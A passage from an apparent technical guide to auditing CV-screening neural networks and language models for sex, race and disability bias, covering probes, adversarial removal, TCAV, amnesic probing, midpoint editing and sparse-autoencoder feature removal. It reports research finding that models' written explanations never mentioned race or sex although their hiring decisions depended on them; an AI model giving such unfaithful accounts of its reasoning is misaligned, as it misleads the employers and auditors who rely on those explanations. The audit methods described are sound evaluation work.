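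Such indirect clues can make sex easier to detect in CVs than one would expect from the number of pronouns. They also make it harder to tell whether a probe has detected sex or something correlated with it.

### Probing again after removal

Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that a layer is free of a protected attribute, even when developers have tried to remove it. Many developers use adversarial training, as in SensitiveNets, which trains the network to make a classifier fail at predicting the attribute. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) found that this classifier's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the finished representations did substantially better. This held across several tasks, data sets and demographic attributes. The classifier is still being trained alongside the network, so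 it can fail because the attribute has become harder to detect, even though the attribute is still there. An auditor should therefore freeze the network and train a new probe from scratch.

In their 2025 experiment, Peña and colleagues used adversarial training on the 300-unit layer of their BERT and RoBERTa scorers, which were trained on gender-biased scores. The selection ratio rose from 0.441 to 0.845 with BERT and from 0.493 to 0.831 with RoBERTa. The shortlists also became more accurate. BERT's included 83.0% of the best 500 applicants, up from 71.2%. With each model, the number of women shortlisted was still about two standard deviations below half.

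To see what remained in the BERT scorer's layer, the researchers used t-SNE, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points on a page and tries to keep similar lists close together. Before the adversarial training, most applicants fell into two regions, one for each sex. Afterwards they formed clusters by job sector, but men and women were still distinguishable within each cluster, so the scorer had kept some information about sex. The plot doesn't show how much, because t-SNE can distort distances and doesn't measure how accurately sex could be predicted for new people. A probe trained separately within each sector would have measured how much information remained.

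Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared adversarial training with removing explicit indicators of sex from the biographies. They trained all their scorers on the gender-biased scores. The table shows the range of results across their nine ways of turning text into numbers.

| Biographies | Adversarial training | Selection ratio, top 100 | Divergence between men's and women's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
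| Original | No | 0.235–0.333 | 0.163–0.273 |
| Original | Yes | 0.351–0.695 | 0.034–0.160 |
| Scrubbed | No | 0.667–0.923 | 0.012–0.031 |

Scrubbing was clearly more effective. Adding adversarial training to the scrubbed biographies helped with only some encodings. But classifiers could still predict sex from the scrubbed texts and the competencies with up to 80.2% accuracy. That figure came from the larger of two OpenAI embedding models, which may detect subtler differences in wording.

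That accuracy describes the inputs, not a layer of the scorer. The researchers report no new probe on the adversarially trained layers, so we don't know how much those layers still encoded sex. The improved selection ratios are evidence that the scorers relied less on sex, but they don't measure that encoding.

Some newer methods leave less of the attribute for repeated probing to recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removes gender from representations of biographies in Bias in Bios, the collection that supplied FairCVtest's texts. The paper tests the result mainly with a five-layer neural network, then with three other kinds of probe. Those three identified gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the larger group. They still predicted profession correctly about three quarters of the time, so the representations retained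 useful information.

The same paper shows why one kind of probe isn't enough. On another data set, where guessing is right 50.1% of the time, a four-layer neural network identified the removed attribute only 52.9% of the time, but a much simpler method that compares each case with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3%. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which studies whether representations of clinical text reveal patients' recorded race, likewise warns that a stronger classifier may recover information that a probe did not.

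### A readable name with no measured effect

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. One used more features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", and the other was more direct. They also added an instruction to sign off with one of 20 common first names, ten associated with women and ten with men.

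They trained logistic regression probes on every layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The gender of the sign-off name was readable with 71.7% accuracy at layer 5, the peak, and mostly with 61% to 68% accuracy in later layers. The writing style was readable with 98.8% accuracy. Yet the name had no significant effect on any of six measures of the responses, including length, vocabulary and readability, in any of the three types of document. Style did have an effect. For job applications, the average readability score was 34.2 with a woman's name and 34.4 with a man's when the request used the style associated with women, and 31.0 and 30.4 when it used the direct style. (A higher score means easier text.)

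Van Koevering and Field conclude that the model encodes the name's gender but does not use it to generate the response. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probes and the responses seem to come from different models. The probes were trained on Llama, but according to the paper, results come from GPT-4 unless labeled otherwise, and the table of name effects has no other label.

The 71.7% result also needs a control. Each name appeared in about 100 of the 2,068 requests, and the researchers don't say whether they kept all of a name's requests in the same split. The probe could have learned to recognise individual names without finding anything that women's names have in common. To check this, they could have randomly assigned the 20 names to two groups and trained the probe again. If it still reached about 70%, the original result would show only that the layer distinguishes names.

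## Measuring how a protected concept moves the prediction

A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the attribute when it scores applicants. One way to find out is to measure how the score changes when a layer's representation moves slightly in the direction that represents "woman". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A concept can be anything people can define with examples, such as stripes in a photograph or the sex of a CV's author. It doesn't have to be one of the network's inputs or labels, and the network doesn't need retraining.

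### From examples to a score

1. Gather examples that have the concept, and random examples for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and save one layer's representations.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept vector.
5. For each case under study, compute the derivative of the prediction along the vector.
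6. Report the share of cases with a positive derivative.

If $h(x)$ is the layer's representation, $c$ is the rest of the network and $v$ is the concept vector, the derivative is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{c(h(x)+\epsilon v) - c(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla c(h(x)) \cdot v,$$

and the TCAV score for a set of cases $X$ is

$$\frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}.$$

For an image classifier, $X$ is usually every picture with one label, such as "zebra". For a hiring network, an auditor can choose $X$ to be the applicants who matter most, such as those near the cutoff.

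Suppose an invented hiring network has a layer with two units. The concept vector for "woman" is (0.6, 0.8), and one candidate's gradient is (−0.5, 0.2), which means that the score falls as the first unit rises and increases as the second unit rises. The derivative is

$$0.6 \times (-0.5) + 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.14.$$

Moving towards "woman" by 0.1 lowers this candidate's score by about 0.014 points. Other candidates have different gradients because the later layers are not linear. If the derivative is positive for 18 of 100 candidates and negative for 82, the TCAV score is 0.18. A TCAV score near 1 means the concept nearly always raises the prediction, and one near 0.5 means its effect has no consistent direction.

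Kim and colleagues also train vectors on examples of two opposing concepts, instead of one concept and random examples. This works well for sex, because a random set of CVs would include women's CVs. A vector trained on women's CVs against men's can be reversed to represent "not woman". Every derivative then changes sign, so the candidate's derivative changes from −0.14 to +0.14 and the TCAV score becomes 0.82.

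### Comparing the score with random concepts

Any two sets of CVs produce a vector, even if nothing meaningful distinguishes them. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors, each with a different random set, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, usually train 30. They compare these with vectors for random concepts, which separate one random set from another, and require a p-value below 0.01.

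Suppose the hiring auditor trains 30 vectors for "woman" and gets an average TCAV score of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Thirty random concepts average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{0.20 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.05^2/30 + 0.25^2/30}} \approx -6.4,$$

which easily passes.

But the test compares averages, and the scores of single random concepts vary a lot. If those scores follow a bell curve, about one in nine is 0.20 or lower. A random concept can have an extreme score when the candidates' gradients are similar, because a random direction then raises most candidates' predictions or lowers most of them. The 30 vectors for "woman" also share the same women's CVs, so the vectors are similar and their scores cluster. Thirty vectors built around one arbitrary set of CVs could cluster too. The auditor should therefore also report how many random concepts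 have a score as extreme as the real one.

If the scores don't follow a bell curve, the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* recommends a test that doesn't assume one. It also recommends correcting for the number of concepts tested. For an auditor who tests sex, race, age and disability, the simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by four.

### Tests on image classifiers

Kim and colleagues tested the method on networks whose behaviour they could partly check another way. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always correct for one network and less reliable for the others. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been relying on the picture.

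For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the score rose too. Fifty people who saw maps of the important pixels rather than TCAV scores identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. The match between the TCAV scores and the networks' reliance on the picture is good evidence that TCAV can detect what a network uses, though a caption is much easier to separate from a picture than sex is from occupation in a CV.

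The researchers also tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. They found that the "female" concept was highly relevant to the label "apron" and that a race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The race effect was stronger in layers closer to the output. Neither sex nor race was among the networks' labels.

### The doctor classifier

Du and colleagues illustrate TCAV with an image network that recognises doctors. They say that testing it with TCAV showed the network had learned gender, and that the "not woman" concept would "dramatically increase" its confidence that a picture showed a doctor. They conclude that the network discriminates against women, but they give no score, layer or data set, and cite Kim and colleagues only for the method.

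Kim and colleagues' paper contains no such result. Doctors appear only in its appendix, which sorts pictures of them by similarity to a "lab coat" vector. The example probably comes from a talk by Kim. *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, the slides for that talk, introduces the goal of TCAV with a network that measures "doctor-ness" and a chart of scores for "women" and "not women". The talk then lists three results, none of which involves the doctor classifier: the caption experiment, the biases in the two image classifiers, and a model of diabetic eye disease.

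Other sources use the example in the same way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains TCAV with "doctorness" and the concept woman/not woman. Google's *At I/O '19* (2019) presents a hypothetical case in which TCAV "could reveal" that a model treated being male as an important characteristic of doctors.

The doctor classifier is therefore best treated as an illustration, since no published measurement seems to support it. A TCAV score couldn't have supported the word "dramatically" anyway, because it measures how often the prediction rises, not by how much. The "apron" result is a better example of gender bias, because researchers measured it with TCAV.

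### Example sets that differ in more than the concept

A concept vector represents whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples. Suppose one unit of a layer is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and another is 1 for women and 0 for men. A network that selects surgeons gives nurses lower scores and does not use sex, so its gradient is (−0.5, 0). The auditor's two sets are women, 80% of whom are nurses, and men, 30% of whom are nurses.

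The simplest way to get a concept vector is to subtract the men's average representation from the women's. This gives (0.5, 1), or about (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length 1. The derivative along this vector is −0.22 for every applicant, so the TCAV score is 0, as if the network always penalised women. If the auditor chooses examples with equal shares of nurses among women and men, the vector becomes (0, 1) and the derivative is zero.

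The TCAV score is still 0 because the formula counts only positive derivatives. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the formula treats zero and negative derivatives alike. An auditor should therefore count positive, negative and zero derivatives separately.

Nicolson and colleagues used artificial pictures of coloured shapes to demonstrate the problem of overlapping concepts. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. The concept "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class definition. The researchers think the network probably didn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. But red could still have added to the network's confidence. Recolouring the triangles would have settled the question.

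The comparison examples matter as much as the concept examples. In a test on skin cancer images, Nicolson and colleagues replaced random comparison images with images that lacked the medical feature being tested. Features with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often had the most similar vectors, probably because they had the same comparison images. The researchers concluded that the vectors did not represent the features they were named after.

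One recommended check is the cosine similarity between related concept vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In the recruitment network, an auditor could compare the vector for "woman" with the vectors for nursing and other occupations. If the "woman" vector is similar to any of these, the auditor can retrain it on examples with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

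Even with well-matched examples, the derivative along the classifier's direction can have the wrong sign. Suppose the first unit carries sex plus the length of the CV, and the second carries only length. The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel out length, which gives the vector (0.71, −0.71). If the gradient of the score is (0.2, 0.5), the derivative along this vector is −0.21. But changing sex alone moves only the first unit, which raises the score.

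Subtracting the groups' averages avoids this error if men's and women's CVs are equally long on average. Schnoor and colleagues describe this as a form of "PatternCAV", which Pahde and colleagues developed in 2025 to reduce the influence of noise on concept vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, also recommend this method when an auditor needs a stable vector. In their tests on tabular data, subtracting averages gave the least variable vectors for a given amount of computing, and they cite a finding that it is about 46 times as fast as logistic regression.

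### Results that change with the layer

A concept's measured influence on a prediction can change sign between layers. In a network trained on the coloured shapes, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class when measured in one layer and a negative influence when measured in the next. The classifiers identified the shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers, so poor detection doesn't explain the contradiction.

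Agreement between layers is scored from 0, when half of the layers point each way, to 1, when all of them agree. The average was 0.84 for the coloured shapes and 0.87 for a standard image classifier. But 23% of the results for the shapes and 14% of those for the image classifier were 0.5 or lower, so at most three quarters of the layers agreed in those cases.

Nicolson and colleagues also proved that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear except for a periodic component. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. Vectors in different layers may capture different aspects of the same concept, so the researchers recommend testing several layers and treating contradictory scores as inconclusive.

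If nothing non-linear follows a layer, the gradient is the same for every input, so the TCAV score is exactly 0 or 1. In the recruitment network, only the final unit follows the 20-unit layer. That unit squeezes its result into the range from 0 to 1, which changes the size of the derivative but not its sign, so the sign would still be the same for all applicants. The 40-unit layer is therefore the better place to compute a TCAV score, but the auditor can check whether the derivative has the same sign in the 20-unit layer.

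### Counting signs

Three invented networks illustrate how little a share of positive derivatives can reveal.

| Network | Derivatives for 100 applicants | TCAV score | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.001 for everyone | 0 | −0.001 |
| B | +0.01 for 60, −0.50 for 40 | 0.60 | −0.194 |
| C | +0.30 for 50, −0.30 for 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Network A has the most alarming TCAV score but a negligible penalty. Network B heavily penalises 40 applicants, but its TCAV score suggests a mild advantage for women. Network C looks neutral on both measures, yet it might favour women for nursing jobs and penalise them for surgical ones. Computing the results separately for each occupation would show whether it does.

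Kim and colleagues note that a measure could include the size of the derivatives. These sizes are hard to compare between networks, because doubling all of a layer's numbers can halve the derivative without changing any predictions. To correct for this, the auditor can multiply the derivative by the distance between the average man and the average woman along the vector. If that distance is 1.5, the candidate's derivative of −0.14 becomes an estimated penalty of 0.21 points.

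Counting signs also makes the score unstable. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants have clearly positive derivatives, 20 have clearly negative ones, and 30 have derivatives just below zero. A new random set of comparison examples changes the vector slightly and can make all 30 positive, which moves the TCAV score from 0.50 to 0.80.

Wenkmann and Garreau studied this problem with images, tables, text, and images combined with text. Their examples include the concept "female" in a network that predicts income from the Adult data. As they added random examples, the variance of the concept vectors fell in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but the variance of the TCAV scores often stopped falling. The scores depend on the signs of derivatives, and when a derivative's true value is zero, a more precise vector can still give it either sign. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random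 examples into several modest sets, training a vector on each, and averaging the scores.

Schnoor and colleagues propose using all the examples for one vector and replacing each sign with a gradual score:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{\kappa\,S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of applicants, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of applicant $i$'s derivative due to the choice of examples. If $\kappa=1$, each term is the estimated probability that the true derivative is positive. With $\tau = 0.10$, a derivative of −0.14 contributes 0.08 and one of −0.01 contributes 0.46, while the original score counts both as 0.

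Another choice of $\kappa$ gives the same average as Wenkmann and Garreau's repeated runs, and the variance is no higher if the noise is normally distributed. This makes the new method attractive when there are few concept examples, although Schnoor and colleagues' experiments used photographs of birds, not hiring data.

The gradual score is more stable, but it still doesn't measure the size of a penalty. It compares each derivative with the uncertainty of the estimate, which shrinks as the auditor adds examples. With 100 times as many examples, $\tau$ would fall to about 0.01, and the trivial derivative of −0.01 would contribute 0.16 instead of 0.46. The auditor should also report the estimated penalty in points for this reason.

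### A slope describes only small changes

Multiplying a derivative by the distance between men and women assumes that the score changes at a constant rate over that distance. But the derivative, like an ordinary gradient, is zero where the score has levelled off. If a penalty stops growing at 0.3 points, a woman whose biography is full of pronouns could lose 0.3 points because of her sex and still have a derivative of zero. The applicants whose sex is most obvious could therefore appear to face no penalty.

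Adding more concept examples can't fix this, because the slope is correct at that point. The auditor has to make a larger change, either by editing the CV or by adding or removing the direction while the network runs, and then measure the score again. For language models, *LIBERTy* (2026) provides a benchmark that systematically compares concept-based explanations with the effects of counterfactual changes. CV screening is one of its three tasks.

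Like a linear probe, a concept vector misses any pattern that no weighted sum of the layer's numbers can capture. Wenkmann and Garreau describe an alternative, concept activation regions, which represents a concept as a region with a curved boundary. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of random examples, while the computation for an ordinary concept vector grows in proportion to that number.

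### Choosing between TCAV and a probe

The linear classifier that produces a concept vector is a probe, so the auditor should check its accuracy on new examples before computing derivatives. In the skin cancer test, classifiers trained with random comparison images identified the medical features with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Many of the resulting TCAV scores still agreed with medical expectations and were consistent across layers, so an auditor who looked only at the scores could easily have trusted vectors that barely detected the features.

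TCAV is the better choice when a probe has already found the attribute in the network's representations and the auditor wants to know whether the score responds to it. If two networks both encode sex but only one penalises women, TCAV could help distinguish them. The auditor needs access to the network's gradients and concept examples that differ in little besides sex.

A probe is better than a derivative for checking a claim that developers have removed an attribute from a layer. A derivative near zero would show only that small changes in one direction have little effect on the current network's prediction, while the layer could still encode the attribute in another form. A probe is also more useful when a company plans to use the same CV representations in several models, because a later model could learn to use information about sex that the current one doesn't use. It also needs only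 the saved representations, which a vendor may share even if it won't provide the network.

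## Editing the layer to see whether decisions change

A probe can detect sex in a layer even if that information has no effect on anyone's score, and a TCAV derivative describes only the effect of very small changes to the layer's activations. A more direct test is to remove the attribute from the layer while the network runs and see whether the decisions change. If different people get interviews, the decisions depended on something the edit removed. The auditor then has to check that this was the attribute itself and not something correlated with it.

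### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried this on BERT's original task, predicting words. They removed one property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final representation of each word and had BERT predict the word from what was left. If BERT used the property, its accuracy should fall.

To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to predict it, deleted the directions that the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe was at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. Any damage to a representation can lower accuracy, so they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

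| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (basic) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
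| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe usually detected whether a word started a phrase, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09, though six is too few to show that the two are unrelated. The result for phrase starts also depended on the task. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its training, removing the phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random deletions did.

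The first row of the table shows the method's main weakness. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions destroys nearly everything, whichever directions they are. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests. In two of them, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property's directions, so those tests gave no evidence that BERT used the property.

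Mean projection gave clearer results. It deletes only the direction between each group's average and the average of all other examples. For the detailed parts of speech, deleting 45 such directions reduced word accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after deleting 45 random directions. A second method, LEACE, worked about as well and guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property. With only two groups, such as men and women, mean projection deletes a single direction. Mean projection can be sensitive to outliers, so the random control is still worth running.

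### Deleting a direction or moving it to the midpoint

Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 that points from the men's average representation towards the women's. An applicant's position along it is $h \cdot u$. Deleting the direction sets this position to zero:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

Midpoint editing sets it to the value halfway between the groups:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(m_w \cdot u + m_m \cdot u\bigr),$$

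where $m_w$ and $m_m$ are the average representations of women and men.

Suppose a layer has two units, $u$ is (0.6, 0.8), and the rest of the network computes the score as $0.5 + 0.1h_1 - 0.2h_2$. A woman's representation is (4, 2) and an equally qualified man's is (2.8, 0.4). Their positions along $u$ are 4 and 2. If these are also the average positions for women and men, the midpoint is 3.

| Edit | Woman's representation | Man's representation | Woman's score | Man's score |
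|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | (2.8, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Direction deleted | (1.6, −1.2) | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Moved to the midpoint | (3.4, 1.2) | (3.4, 1.2) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both edits close the gap, but deletion also raises both scores to 0.90. Deletion sets the position to zero, which isn't neutral here because it is even further from the women's average than the man's own position is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts such edits on a common scale, where +1 is a case's own value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the value of a matching case from the other group. On this scale, deletion is a dose of −3 for the woman and +3 for the man.

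The midpoint shows whether the score depends on the direction, but it doesn't show what the woman's score would have been if she were a man. With a cutoff of 0.65, both applicants would be rejected after midpoint editing. To find out whether the woman lost a place because of her sex, the auditor should move her to the men's average instead, which gives her a score of 0.70, above the cutoff.

### Race and sex in CV screening

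In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used midpoint editing on language models that screened CVs. They took 111 real CVs for information technology jobs, varied the names to signal race and sex, and asked each model whether to interview the applicant. The prompts also told the models not to discriminate, and the researchers averaged the results over four wordings of this instruction.

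With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's interview rate was 11 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white ones, up from a gap of about 2 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the details came from Meta. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

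Across the experiments, the gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers removed one possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description of itself.

The models also responded to applicants' colleges. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges.

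Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or sex in the written explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants, and changing the demographic signal reversed its decision on 63 CVs. Its reasoning about those 63 never mentioned race or sex either, so an employer who read such explanations to check for discrimination would not detect it.

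Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models. They calculated race and gender directions from a separate set of invented scenarios and, as each model read a CV, moved its representations to the midpoints at every word and in every layer. The gaps were then typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. To check whether the edit reduced general ability, they tested the models before and after it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mistral Small 24B lost 0.10 percentage points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.48. Gemma-3 27B lost 1.11 points, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.71, which lowered its accuracy to 69.48%.

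In early trials, deleting the directions instead of moving them to the midpoint damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

In settings without bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%, so it didn't close the gaps by making the models accept or reject everyone. The CVs in each comparison had the same qualifications, so the gaps can't have come from differences in merit. Together, these facts are strong evidence that the models' decisions depended on the race and gender directions.

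The models probably inferred race from the college. Their preference for Howard over Georgetown could have been about prestige or location, but editing the layer using a race direction calculated from other texts removed much of it.

The edit doesn't identify the layer where race entered the decision, because it changed every layer at once. Editing a single layer might not identify it either, because later layers of a language model can take in the name again from other positions in the text. The 63 reversed decisions came from Claude 4 Sonnet, while the edits were made to open models, so we don't know whether an edit would have prevented those reversals. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

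### What alignment training changed

Companies usually use language models that have been through alignment, a later stage of training that teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied how alignment affects hiring decisions. They generated applicants for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, and explicitly stated each applicant's sex, race and disability. They tested 20 aligned models and 9 that had only the initial training on ordinary text.

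The table compares the aligned models with human employers. The human figures come from earlier experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications and counted the positive responses.

| Comparison | Aligned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women, relative to men | 13% more often | 4% more often |
| Black applicants, relative to white ones | 9% more often | 32% less often |
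| Disabled applicants, relative to others | 6% less often | 41% less often |

The models favor women and Black applicants, as Karvonen and Marks also found, whereas human employers tend to disfavor Black applicants. Disabled applicants do worse with both the models and human employers, though the models' penalty is much smaller.

The models' gaps correspond to selection ratios of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.94, which would all pass the four-fifths rule. The human ratios for race and disability, 0.68 and 0.59, would fail. The models' preferences could still be unlawful, since US law also protects men and white people from discrimination.

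Wang and colleagues compared ten models with their unaligned versions to isolate the effect of alignment. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black applicants by 413%, and increased the disability penalty by 152%. The unaligned models hardly responded to anything in the profiles, and alignment also raised the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black applicants therefore grew by roughly 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank by a quarter or more.

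The researchers also measured how far information about sex, race or disability moved the decision towards hiring at each layer of Olmo-3-32B, a model with public training data. They then subtracted the same measurement for the unaligned version. The differences were near zero in the early layers and diverged in the deeper ones.

| Attribute | Shift at the final layer | Average shift over all layers |
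|---|---|---|
| Sex (women) | +0.267 | +0.094 |
| Race (Black) | +0.440 | +0.184 |
| Disability | −0.083 | +0.049 |

Disability also had the lowest average shift in a smaller Olmo model and in Qwen 2.5-72B. In Olmo-3-32B its average shift was slightly positive, so the push towards rejection occurred only in the deeper layers.

This comparison shows where the shift occurs but doesn't test whether it causes the penalty. An auditor could test that by moving the deeper layers' activations to the midpoint of the disability direction and checking whether the hiring rate for disabled applicants rises.

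Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the alignment data. In the safety portion of Olmo 3's data, texts arguing for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. That is a plausible cause, but with only three groups, the match could easily be a coincidence. Retraining the model with more such texts about disability would test this properly.

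### Perceived competence

A model may also represent the groups as differing in competence without this affecting its decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an expertise direction by taking the average representation of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." An applicant's expertise score is the position of their representation along this direction.

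They first checked that the direction affects hiring. Using the same kind of CVs as Karvonen and Marks, they shifted three models' representations both ways along this direction and recorded the share of applicants each model would hire.

| Model | Pushed towards novice | No edit | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
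| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Expertise scores differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss a bias in the representations, and that this bias might surface under other prompts or after further training.

That is possible, but the edits were much cruder than the differences they were meant to explain. A large edit can change many decisions even if the natural difference between groups is too small to change any. In Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so a high expertise score did not reliably indicate acceptance. Similarly, a probe could detect sex in the Neutral recruitment network, although the network's shortlist was nearly equal.

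A more relevant edit would give every applicant the same expertise score and leave the rest of the representation unchanged. If this changed one group's hiring rate more than another's, the differences in perceived competence would be affecting hiring decisions. They might be cancelling out some other preference.

### Removing features from an occupation classifier

A single direction can mix several concepts. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as female pronouns or legal vocabulary.

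SHIFT, a method from Samuel Marks and other researchers, uses these features to remove bias from a classifier. It finds the features that most affect the prediction, a person picks out those related to gender, and the method sets them to zero. In the usual test, researchers train a classifier on biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset in which gender and profession coincide, such as those of male professors and female nurses, then test it on balanced data.

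Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which uses regression to find the important features. CircuitLasso took about an eighth to a seventh as long as SHIFT. "Worst group" is the accuracy for the combination of gender and profession with the most errors. The last column shows how accurately gender can still be predicted from the classifier's representation.

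| Language model and treatment | Profession accuracy | Worst group | Gender still readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, biased classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| With SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| With CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 75.8% | 50.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, biased classifier | 70.8% | 23.4% | 78.2% |
| With SHIFT | 77.1% | 67.9% | 52.8% |
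| With CircuitLasso | 81.5% | 69.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.7% | 90.5% | 50.0% |

Removing the features does not change the classifier itself, so its improvement is evidence that it had used gender. SHIFT closed 86% of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and the balanced one for Pythia-70M, but only 25% for Gemma-2-9B.

Gender was almost unreadable in both models after the edit, so leftover gender information can't easily explain the difference. The biased classifier for Gemma-2-9B had probably learned too little about the professions themselves. When Yin and colleagues retrained it on the edited features, it reached 96.0% with SHIFT, so the features still held the necessary information and the old classifier had not learned to use it. As with the masked CV scorers, the retrained classifier's success is weak evidence of how the old one made its decisions.

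Results were much worse when software chose the features without human help. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) had a program choose and delete the 20 features most closely tied to gender in Pythia-70M. Their best version closed 6.6% of the gap for professors and nurses, and 1.3% to 4.5% for three other pairs of jobs. Yin and colleagues had people check the features, but they also deleted 41 to 49 of them for the same model and used different autoencoders, so several things could explain the difference.

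One likely cause is that autoencoders spread gender over many similar features. Combining eight autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights lowered the result for professors and nurses to 2.1%. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the combined set contained more near-copies of the gender features than the 20 they deleted. The researchers knew the classifier used gender because they had planted the bias in the training data, but in an ordinary audit, such a small effect might be mistaken for proof that it hardly did.

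### Attention heads in an image model

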